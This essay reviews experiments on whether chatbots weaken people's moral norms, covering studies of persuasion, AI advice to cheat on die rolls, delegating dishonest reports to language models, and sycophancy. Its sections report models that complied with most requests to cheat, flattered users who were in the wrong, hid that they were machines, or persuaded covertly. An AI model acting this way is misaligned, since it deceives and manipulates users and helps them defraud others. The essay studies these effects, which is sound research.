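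Drift is probably the smallest of these problems. The conspiracy study left out a control group because earlier experiments with the same design had found essentially no change in people who talked with a model about something unrelated. But such a control group can only rule out drift. To separate the effect of ChatGPT's arguments from the effect of thinking about meat, some participants would have to discuss meat with a model that took no side. The preprint, *Changes in Attitudes Toward Meat Consumption*, describes the conversation as open-ended, so ChatGPT may not have argued very forcefully. Karakaş and Jaeger call their evidence preliminary.

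Even with a perfect control group, the study would be weak evidence about the vegetarian. A questionnaire can measure "commitment to eating meat", but few people have resolved to keep eating meat no matter what they have to sacrifice. The participants became less attached to a habit. Any moral arguments they heard would have favoured a stricter norm, whereas the vegetarian would be giving one up.

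It isn't obvious whether it is easier to persuade a meat eater to give up meat or a vegetarian to eat it. A meat eater who hears about slaughterhouses only has to apply a dislike of cruelty that he probably already has, while the vegetarian would have to set hers aside. But lamb tastes good and refusing it is awkward, so an argument for eating it supports what she is already tempted to do. Karakaş and Jaeger's participants changed their answers without any such temptation, but changing an answer had no consequences for them.

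*Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025) also studied persuasion towards the stricter diet. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), 33 people pretended to be considering whether to go vegan, buy an electric car or go to graduate school. Each then chatted with either a human persuader or GPT-4, which had instructions not to reveal that it was a computer. Participants found GPT-4 more persuasive and more empathetic, but the human persuaders were better at finding out new things about them.

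People who are only pretending to face a decision have no commitment to defend, so the overall result is weak evidence about conviction. The difference in skill may matter more, since people seem most willing to reconsider a moral conviction when an argument addresses their own reasons for holding it. However, GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Mild and extreme opinions

If strong views protect people from persuasion, a conversation should have less effect on those who start with more extreme opinions. The most useful figures come from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built, and studied their opinions of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

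Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it slipped in arguments against their view whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. A control group also used the ordinary version but finished with a chat about autumn. The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while the covert arguments moved them by only 0.034.

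Participants had rated basic income from 1 to 5 beforehand, so nobody could start more than 2 points from the middle. For each point of distance from the middle, the effect of the open conversation was 0.078 standard deviations smaller. The effect of the covert arguments was 0.007 standard deviations smaller, which could easily be chance. If we assume the average participant started 1 point from the middle, the effects in standard deviations would be roughly as follows:

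| Starting distance from the middle | One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 point | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 2 points | 0.28 | 0.03 |

According to these figures, one open conversation moves people with the most extreme opinions nearly four fifths as far as it moves the average participant. In the torture study, students with the strongest moral convictions also moved about four fifths as far as the average student, though the close match is probably a coincidence.

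The estimate for the open conversation is imprecise. Allowing for chance, the reduction per point could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.15. At the top of that range, people with the most extreme opinions would move by about 0.2 standard deviations and neutral people by about 0.5. People who started neutral had no view to give up, and when the researchers left them out, the reduction was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15). The vegetarian's case depends on whether strong views resist persuasion better than mild ones, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that having any view helps.

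The results for the covert arguments are inconclusive too. Their average effect was so small that even if they had no effect at the ends of the scale, the study might not have detected the difference.

Which side people were on may have mattered more than how extreme they were. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, a bigger gap than the one between neutral and extreme participants in the table. Perhaps the arguments against basic income are better, or perhaps its supporters had thought less about the drawbacks. Either way, how much a person's view shifts may depend on which arguments they have already heard, and after ten years the vegetarian has presumably heard most of the arguments for eating lamb.

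People can also give an extreme rating without holding a strong conviction. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans are likely to have settled views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Someone who answered 5 might have decided on the spot that basic income sounded good.

The vegetarian might be at greater risk from covert persuasion than these voters. Their chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, because people rarely said anything that made it relevant. A vegetarian who asks for recipes every week gives a chatbot far more opportunities to mention meat. However, participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, so frequent brief remarks may have little combined effect.

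### Topics that divide people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared strongly and weakly held opinions by topic. They had 900 people each debate one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received personal details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. The researchers sorted the propositions into low, medium and high opinion strength using earlier ratings from 60 other people.

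Across all topics, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 given their personal details than against a human without them. This advantage remained clear on low- and medium-strength topics. On high-strength topics it was 64%, with a margin of error from −15% to 216%, so it was not statistically significant.

GPT-4's advantage could have been as large on topics people feel strongly about as it was overall, because the overall figure of 81% is well inside the margin of error for those topics. Only 50 of the debates on them were against GPT-4 with personal details. The figures also compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so its advantage would stay the same if people with strong opinions resisted both equally well.

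The participants also may not have been defending what they believed. The strength ratings came from other people, so someone debating a high-strength topic might not have cared about it. And the researchers assigned sides at random, so a supporter of school uniforms might have had to argue against them while GPT-4 argued for them.

A less prominent result of the study may be more relevant to the vegetarian. In every condition except debates against GPT-4 with personal details, people tended to move towards the side the researchers had assigned them. The vegetarian might therefore become more attached to her diet after defending it in a conversation. But if she asks a chatbot to help her explain to her partner why she is going to eat the lamb, she is practising the case for eating meat, which might weaken her conviction.

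The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.07). In any case, the model was given details such as age and party, which are very different from a person's reasons for giving up meat.

### Moral issues and party loyalties

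*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing issues by moral conviction. GPT-4 argued against Americans' views on immigration in one experiment, and in the other against their views on controversial social and political topics in schools, such as whether the government should do more to stop teachers from bringing their own politics into class. The experiments had 1,862 and 1,819 participants, including control groups that read or chatted about board games. Opinions generally shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

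Argyle and colleagues cite research showing that liberals tend to have stronger moral convictions about immigration, and they expected conservatives to have the stronger convictions about schools. GPT-4 moved people with liberal views less on immigration than on schools, as we would expect if conviction makes people harder to persuade. This result agrees with the older research on moral attitudes, but it has other possible explanations. Different people took part in the two experiments, and GPT-4 may have produced better arguments about schools. The groups with liberal views on schools were also small, with 49 to 68 people for each kind of message.

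The researchers say they can't tell these explanations apart. They broke down their results by whether people started out liberal, conservative or neutral, not by how strongly they held their views.

Motivational interviewing was often the least effective of the four methods in these experiments. In this method, the persuader offers no new arguments and asks questions that help people change their own minds. The idea is that people with firm views argue back when someone challenges them directly, so a gentler approach might work better. A single generic message worked about as well as anything else.

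Many people keep their party loyalty for decades, so it is closer to a commitment than an opinion about school rules is. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for particular candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, potential voters in three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, even in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the US shift at nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, and reports that people with strong partisan identities moved too.

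The participants shifted their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This counts against the view that conviction protects people as soon as they recognise an opponent. It fits better with the idea that people are less defensive with a machine than with a rival's supporter. Salvi and colleagues similarly found that people who believed they had debated an AI agreed more with their opponent afterwards, perhaps because it's easier to concede a point when there is no human to lose to. But people may instead have guessed that they were facing an AI because the arguments were so good.

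Four points is also a small shift for a committed voter. If a Trump voter's support for Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100, he still won't vote for her. PsyPost reports that the chatbots were particularly effective at softening the views of opposition voters, but these voters' views also had the most room to change, so they may not have been easier to persuade.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measures persuasion mainly as an average across UK adults, which combines people with firm views and people with weak ones. In the study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

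If strongly held opinions revert faster than weakly held ones, most of those 4 points would come from people who hadn't cared much beforehand. That would be reassuring about gradual changes in the vegetarian's beliefs, but less so about the dinner, because she consulted the chatbot only an hour before it and the effect would have had little time to fade.

### The issue that matters most to each person

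An opinion about immigration may be central to one participant's life and trivial to another, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked each participant which political issue was most important to them and used GPT-3 to write arguments about it. According to the early version of the paper, they randomly assigned participants to different mixtures of arguments for and against their own position.

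The researchers wanted to test a long-standing theory of motivated reasoning, which predicts that people who read arguments against a deeply held view will defend it and become more extreme. The early version of the project found no sign of this. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by one of the researchers, describes a more complicated final result. Mild arguments against people's most important positions made them less certain and weakened their attitudes, but vitriolic arguments made their attitudes more extreme.

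Of all these studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that a model's arguments can influence people who care about an issue. Every participant read about an issue they had named themselves, and the mild arguments still had an effect. The result for vitriolic arguments also fits the settlers' anger at being offered money. People may resist attacks or insults to what they value more than they resist polite disagreement.

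Chatbots are usually polite. The imagined reply about the lamb never called vegetarianism silly, and even praised the guest's kindness by expressing concern for the host. If insults are what trigger resistance, a strong conviction may hold up less well against a courteous reply than against a relative's joke about rabbit food.

But people can score lower for certainty without changing sides, and the political issue they care about most may not govern their own conduct. Someone can care about gun control more than any other issue without ever having to give anything up for it. GPT-3 also only wrote text for people to read, so they couldn't argue back. Today's models are much more capable and answer objections as people raise them. That might make them more persuasive, or it might give committed people more practice defending their views.

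### Firm beliefs about facts

The best-known example of a model changing firm beliefs involves factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that argued against it. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues themselves found a smaller effect, 0.36, for a single open conversation about basic income, which they chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change.

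So firmly held beliefs are not always harder to change than weakly held ones. In the 2026 conspiracy study, however, researchers chose theories that participants were unsure about. They wanted to compare arguments for and against a theory, and committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many ways besides what they believe. Comparing people with strong and weak opinions raises a similar problem, since those with strong views may also be better informed or more stubborn.

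In an earlier experiment, participants had a short chat with GPT-3. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that the hundreds who had been least supportive of the facts about climate change moved 6% closer to the supportive end of the scale afterward, although they hadn't much liked the chatbot. Regression to the mean could account for some of that change.

Someone who believes the moon landing was faked could be easier to persuade than a vegetarian who is equally sure of their view. This may be because evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but can't show in the same way that killing animals for food is acceptable.

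Many norms depend partly on facts, though. Suppose a man has pledged a tenth of his income to a charity that hands out mosquito nets, and a chatbot gives him good evidence that the nets go unused. He might stop giving to that charity while still believing he should give away a tenth, or he might use the evidence as an excuse to keep the money. The claim that one plate of lamb won't change what any farmer does is also factual. It bears directly on the vegetarian's norm if she gave up meat to reduce the number of animals killed, but hardly at all if she simply refuses to take part in killing. Asking her how strongly she feels about meat wouldn't distinguish these two norms, so researchers who want to know which arguments could persuade her would also have to ask what she thinks her refusal achieves.

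## Advice, approval and delegation in experiments on cheating

Honesty is much easier to study than a norm like vegetarianism, because an experimenter can offer people money to lie and count how many do. Researchers can ask vegetarians what they think of eating meat, but they rarely get to observe what they eat. Most adults presumably accept some norm against lying for profit, so experiments on honesty come closer than opinion surveys to observing people break a norm of their own. Related experiments study the effects of letting a machine do the cheating and of hearing from a chatbot that you behaved well, neither of which requires an argument.

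### A roll that nobody else sees

The standard test is the die-roll task. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researchers pay more for higher numbers. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six gets paid for a six, and nobody can prove they lied.

Researchers can still detect lying in a group. Honest reports average 3.5, the average of the numbers from 1 to 6. Suppose that a share *p* of the group always report a six and everyone else is honest. The average report is then:

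average = (1 − p) × 3.5 + p × 6 = 3.5 + 2.5p

An average of 4.0 therefore implies that *p* is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the group report a six whatever they roll. Luck is unlikely to explain that average in a large group. With 200 honest people, the average would nearly always fall between about 3.3 and 3.7.

The same average could also come from more people telling smaller lies. Suppose the liars roll twice and report the better number. Their reports would average about 4.5, only one point above honest reports, so half the group would have to do this to raise the average to 4.0. The number of sixes helps distinguish these cases. A third of all reports would be sixes if a fifth of the group always reported a six, compared with only about 24% if half the group took the better of two rolls. Small lies are common in practice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) distinguishes full liars,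 partial liars and honest people, and cites a finding that about 50% of people cheat across the usual laboratory tasks.

Researchers can't tell from this task who lied, because anyone who reports a six may have rolled one. They can show that a piece of advice made a group less honest, but not whether the people who cared most about honesty were among those who lied.

### Advice to cheat

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used the task to test whether advice from a language model makes people lie. They registered their plan publicly before collecting data. They recruited 367 people to write advice for someone about to report a die roll. Some advisers could earn £3 if a reader reported the true number, and the others could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained the language model GPT-J on each set of texts, so that one version advised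 honesty and the other advised cheating. After screening out incoherent or unclear texts, they drew 20 of each kind written by people and 20 of each kind written by GPT-J.

Next, the researchers randomly assigned 1,817 other people to nine groups of about 200 for the die-roll task. In eight groups, each person read one piece of advice. The advice encouraged either honesty or cheating, came from either a person or GPT-J, and carried either a label naming its source or a note that the two sources were equally likely. The ninth group read no advice. The payment rose from 50p for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, but only one participant in ten, chosen at random, received it.

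The results for the groups that didn't know the source, and for the group without advice, were as follows:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 21% |
| Be honest (GPT-J) | 4.0 | 22% |
| Be honest (person) | 3.9 | 19% |
| Cheat (GPT-J) | 4.6 | 32% |
| Cheat (person) | 4.6 | 39% |

Some participants in every group lied. Advice to cheat raised the average report by about 0.6, whether GPT-J or a person had written it, and readers who had to guess the author did no better than chance. Labelling the source made no detectable difference either.

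An average of 4.6 would mean, by the formula above, that 44% of people always reported a six. More than half of all reports would then have been sixes, but only 32% were after GPT-J's advice, so many of the liars must have claimed a four or a five. About a sixth of the group would have rolled a six. Among the rest, we estimate that roughly 5% claimed a six when they had read no advice and 19% did after GPT-J's advice to cheat. The advice had a large effect, but about four in five of the people who read it and could have gained by claiming a six didn't claim one.

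The stakes were tiny. Reporting a one as a six added £2.50 to the payoff, but participants had only a one in ten chance of being paid, so the lie was worth 25p on average. This makes the lying more striking, but it also means that people who stayed honest gave up very little. Leib and colleagues note that lying in the task is correlated with dodging fares and skipping work, which is some evidence that it measures more than how people treat a game.

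GPT-J's advice was blunt. One text included the line "there's no harm in being a little bit dishonest", and several mentioned that nobody would see the roll. This leaves some doubt about why the advice worked. Some participants may not have realised before reading it that they could lie without anyone finding out. Others may have taken the advice as permission, since the researchers introduced it as help with the decision. Including a group that read a neutral note saying that nobody could check the roll would have allowed the researchers to separate the effect of this information from the effect of the encouragement.

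### Advice to be honest

It is more surprising that honest advice failed to reduce lying, since the group without advice lied enough to leave room for improvement. Leib and colleagues conclude that such advice doesn't sway people, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that advice to cheat works. If we combine all four groups that read honest advice, the margin of error is wide enough that the advice could have removed up to about half of the lying. Even that would be a much smaller change than the increase in lying from advice to cheat.

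Some of the honest advice was also rather bad. According to the full list of texts that Leib and colleagues published, some readers got advice from GPT-J to make sure that "both dices" showed the same number, although there was only one die. Others read the false claim that the computer could see everything. Another text had a sentence advising people both to be truthful and to try their best to roll high numbers. A sensible paragraph about why honesty matters might have worked better, although the honest advice that people wrote didn't work either.

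Advisers may also recommend cheating without setting out to corrupt anyone. In four extra groups, the researchers used advice from people who would earn whatever their reader earned, or from a version of GPT-J trained on those people's texts. The people's only incentive was for the reader to do well, which a helpful assistant might also aim for. Even so, 16 of the 20 texts by people recommended cheating, as did 11 of the 20 by GPT-J. Average reports in these groups ranged from 4.3 to 4.6.

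### GPT-J and its successors

*Replication Report* recomputed the main findings from the original data and confirmed their direction and size, but it involved no new participants. VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds* describes an earlier version of the experiment with different rules. Two people reported in turn and earned money only if their numbers matched, and advice from a model corrupted people in that version too.

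Both versions used models that are now very old. GPT-J dates from 2021 and has only 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a recent model.

A current model would write better advice than GPT-J, a model from 2021, and could answer a reader who objected that lying is wrong. It might therefore corrupt more people, if it agreed to recommend lying. But better writing may not matter much. GPT-J's clumsy paragraphs did about as well as the ones people wrote, and Landes and colleagues found that a bare recommendation to sell the laptop to the stranger had nearly as much influence as one with good reasons. If readers mainly need somebody to suggest the lie, newer models may have little more effect than GPT-J did.

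### A ready excuse

Leib and colleagues think the advice worked as a justification. People tempted to cheat also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, and advice to cheat may let them do both. The psychologists Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed the underlying theory in 2008, arguing that most people cheat a little when they can but stop before they would have to change their opinion of themselves. That would explain why so many participants claimed a four or a five rather than a six.

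Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how people avoid condemning themselves for breaking their own standards. They may shift responsibility to someone else, play down the harm, or give the act a nicer name. GPT-J's advice offered all three. It called the task "just a game" in one text and wrote in another that readers weren't hurting anyone, and readers could share the blame with their adviser.

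Participants' questionnaire answers give this explanation some support. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read advice to cheat rated overstating a roll as more justifiable (41 against 28) and more common (76 against 67) than people who had read advice to be honest did. But participants answered after reporting their own rolls, so they may have been defending what they had already done, as Leib and colleagues acknowledge.

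Participants' other answers fit less well with the idea that the advice excused them. They mostly held themselves responsible for what they reported, averaging 28 on a scale where 50 meant sharing responsibility equally with the adviser. If the advice had excused them, we might also expect them to feel less guilty, but Leib and colleagues found average guilt of 11 out of 100 after advice to cheat and 8 with no advice. Both figures are low, though, and the people advised to cheat had lied more, so they had more to feel guilty about.

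The theory has also lost some support. In Mazar, Amir and Ariely's best-known experiment, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. A joint replication by 25 laboratories, published in 2018, found no such reduction. People might still use excuses to protect their self-image even if a moral reminder doesn't stop them cheating, but the theory now depends more on other evidence.

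Some of that evidence concerns whether other people accept advice as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, they punished those advised to be selfish less and those advised to be generous more. Participants considered people more responsible when they had followed selfish advice from an AI rather than a human, but didn't punish them more. So other people partly accept selfish advice as an excuse, and they seem to accept it about as much when it comes from an AI.

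If the theory is right, advice to cheat serves as an excuse, so the advice should mainly move people who want the money but are held back by what they would think of themselves. It should have little effect on people who would have lied anyway, who aren't tempted by the money, or who think lying is just as wrong when someone else recommends it. Similarly, a chatbot's remark about the host's feelings could excuse the vegetarian only if some part of her already wants to eat the lamb or avoid the awkwardness of refusing.

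The die-roll results are compatible with this, since most people didn't claim a six, but they don't test it. Leib and colleagues didn't measure how committed anyone was to honesty before giving them advice. A better experiment would ask participants about the norm some weeks earlier, as Bašić and Verrina did, and then let them choose which kind of advice to read. If the excuse theory is right, people looking for an excuse should choose the adviser who recommends cheating, and people who choose the honest adviser but receive advice to cheat anyway should hardly be affected. If they also lied more, that would be evidence against the theory and a reason to worry more about committed people.

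### Giving a machine a goal

People who delegate a task to a machine may not need advice to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine reports for them, and whether this depends on how precisely they must instruct it. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, says the whole project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

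In the first study, 597 Americans each saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. The researchers could therefore tell exactly who had cheated, unlike in the private version. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program (not a language model) in one of three ways. Some wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three data sets to train it on, in which the reports were accurate, somewhat inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

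| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine given a goal on the dial | about 15% |

These differences are very large for research on cheating. Because people were assigned at random, about 95% of those who used the dial would have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves. Only about 15% set the dial to accuracy, so at least 80% of the group would have reported truthfully themselves but were willing to let a machine inflate the rolls.

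Köbis and colleagues explain this by the damage that cheating does to self-image. To write a rule that reports a one as a six, you have to state the lie explicitly. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine and later tell themselves that they never asked for it. Nobody offered these participants a justification for cheating, but using the dial meant they did not need much of one.

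Vagueness probably explains only some of the fall in honesty. It can't explain why even the explicit rules brought honesty down from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected. This may be because a person who writes a rule has to decide only once, instead of typing a false number for each of ten rolls while looking at the true one.

The figure for the dial also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers counted people as honest only if they set the dial fully to accuracy. Someone who moved it one position away counted as a partial cheat, for a gain of about 4 cents if the positions were evenly spaced. Some people may have thought that a setting between accuracy and profit was a reasonable compromise, since the researchers had offered it. The results held up when the labels referred only to how far the machine should prioritise profit, which makes simple confusion less likely.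 Many people also went well beyond a small adjustment. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of those who set a goal chose to cheat fully.

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, whichever kind of instruction it took, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study who had no choice. The researchers had predicted that more people would use the machine when the instructions were vague, which is what would happen if people looked for ways to cheat with a clear conscience. Perhaps people don't seek out an arrangement like this but will take advantage of it once they are in it. That would make it more of a danger to someone who means to be honest, because they could avoid it only by noticing beforehand what it might lead them to do.

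### Asking a language model to cheat

In the later studies, people gave their instructions in ordinary language. The researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions telling both a person and a language model how to report the rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and such requests were no more common in the instructions for the model than in those for a person.

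This is roughly the rate the researchers had found with explicit rules, and far below the 85% found with the dial. Most people in this experiment seem to have written what they meant, although a written instruction can be as vague as a dial if it only asks a model to get the best result it can. The rate may be too high for ordinary life, because everyone had first watched short videos that included examples of dishonest reporting, which could have made cheating seem like an accepted option.

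The larger difference was that human helpers often refused to cheat, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models usually complied. The researchers hired 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, and later tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 on the requests to cheat fully. Llama complied with 79% of these requests and the other models with 98%.

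The researchers found a similar pattern when they replaced the die task with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, people obeyed 26% of the time and language models 61%. In this task participants did want slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they asked machines to declare 83% of the income and human helpers to declare 85%.

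All four models are now old, and a recent one might refuse more often. The comparison still suggests that a person who delegates to a compliant machine loses a chance to reconsider. Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as honest asks an assistant to leave some cash payments off her tax return. A human assistant may look uncomfortable or refuse, and she may then change her mind. If a model simply fills in the form, she misses that chance and breaks her own norm, although the model hasn't persuaded her of anything.

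After trying every option, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it, as did a majority of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues suggest that systems should always let people do the task themselves, or make that the default.

### Being told you were right

A chatbot can also affect how somebody responds after breaking a norm. Suppose the man who promised his laptop to his uncle sells it to the stranger, and then asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong. He believes people should apologise when they let someone down. If the chatbot tells him his decision makes sense, he may conclude that he didn't let anyone down and never apologise, even though he still believes in apologising when he does.

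Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorse what users say they have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

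Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels. They read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that sided with the forum. People who read the approving reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 1.4 points, or 28%, less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

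The second experiment is more relevant because it concerned people's own lives. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, those who had talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1 point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point (10%) less willing to make amends.

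Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) conclude that sycophantic models reduce people's willingness to repair a conflict. But both experiments compared two kinds of reply, and neither included a group that got no reply. The sycophantic model may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other model may have made them more willing than they would have been on their own. The second possibility is quite likely in the first experiment, where the alternative reply told people that they were in the wrong. The difference matters for the man with the laptop, because the chatbot may be talking him out of an apology or only failing to talk him into one.

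The experiments also recorded people's intentions but did not check whether anyone apologised, and for some of the old conflicts it may have been too late. The researchers deliberately asked for fairly minor, ambiguous quarrels, partly so that people's views of them could change. Someone who was sure they had broken a serious promise might be harder to reassure.

Approval seems more likely to keep people from seeing that a norm applies than to argue them out of it. When Cheng and colleagues analysed the conversations, they found that the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to include that person's point of view. A user who hears only about their own reasons could sincerely hold a norm about apologising and still fail to see that it applies. Users nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more, and were more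 willing to use it again.

### Approval and donations

Maier and colleagues point out that the comparison between models and people in the Reddit test is a little unfair, because that forum encourages argument. In their own experiment, people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. The advice came from either ordinary participants or a recent model, ChatGPT-5.5. The experiment also included a group that received no advice, which Cheng's experiments lacked.

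ChatGPT affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, however, it suggested giving the charity an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers did. The model seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to.

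People gave an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice. These gaps could be due to chance, but the margin of error is wide enough that ChatGPT could have reduced donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Keeping lottery money doesn't break a norm for most people, so the result is better evidence about generosity than about honesty or apologies.

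The two sets of results are consistent if approval mostly leaves people's decisions unchanged. Someone who had decided to give £25 and was told this was a fine choice would give £25, as they would have alone. Cheng and colleagues found a difference because they compared approval with replies meant to be less indulgent. On this view, an approving chatbot does the most harm to people who would otherwise have asked a franker adviser, or who were about to reconsider.

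An experiment could test this by recruiting people who have recently let someone down and haven't yet apologised. The researchers would randomly assign them to talk about it with an approving model, a blunt one or nobody, then count the apologies each group sent over the following week.

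## From a changed opinion to a changed action

Most experiments on persuasion end when participants give a new rating. If a chatbot convinced the vegetarian that it was fine to eat a host's lamb, researchers would record a success even if she then left the lamb on her plate. They would also miss the effect of a chatbot that got her to eat the lamb without changing her mind. Even ratings don't always change together. In the Hong Kong study, people came to see some acts as less immoral but did not clearly want less punishment for them. To find out whether changed opinions lead to changed actions, researchers have to measure both.

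### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked with a language model for about seven minutes on average. In most conversations, the model tried to get the participant to sign a real petition, such as one to end the suffering of mother pigs or to let asylum seekers work. The researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. A control group talked with a model about something neutral, such as antibiotics or artificial sweeteners.

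Signing took a little effort. Participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, they raised it by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The second experiment used some newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that models have become more persuasive.

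The conversations also affected decisions about money, though less strongly. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation. Those who had talked about the petition gave 8p more on average, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. In a tedious task that raised money through up to 100 clicks, they made only 2.3 more clicks, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25p of the researchers' money, and the conversations made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organisation.

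These are real effects on behaviour. The signatures in particular are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since signing meant getting emails from a campaign group. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that participants were paid for their attention, which may be hard to get elsewhere. That caution applies less to the vegetarian, because she started the conversation with the chatbot herself and wants to hear the answer.

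### Facts and signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. That pattern would be expected if people signed because the model had changed their minds. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), the increase in support for the petitions had almost no correlation with the increase in signing (r = 0.05). Across the eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance.

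With so few conditions, though, a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be between about −0.5 and 0.55 in the first experiment, and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare conditions, not people. Even if two strategies that change opinions equally get different numbers of signatures, the people who sign might still be the ones whose opinions changed.

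The results on facts are more convincing. In the first experiment, models that gave people information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models that used a randomly chosen persuasive approach. But both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, giving information was the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. In both experiments, conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on opinions (r = 0.87 and 0.85) but not on signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

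Most of the other strategies had little to do with whether the petition was right. In one, the model helped people plan when and how they would sign, which raised signing by 21.2 points. In another, it led them from agreeing with a general value to making a specific pledge, which raised signing by 20.6 points. In others, it told people they were the sort of person who acts on their values, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Signing rose the most, by 23.7 points, when the model could choose freely among all the strategies.

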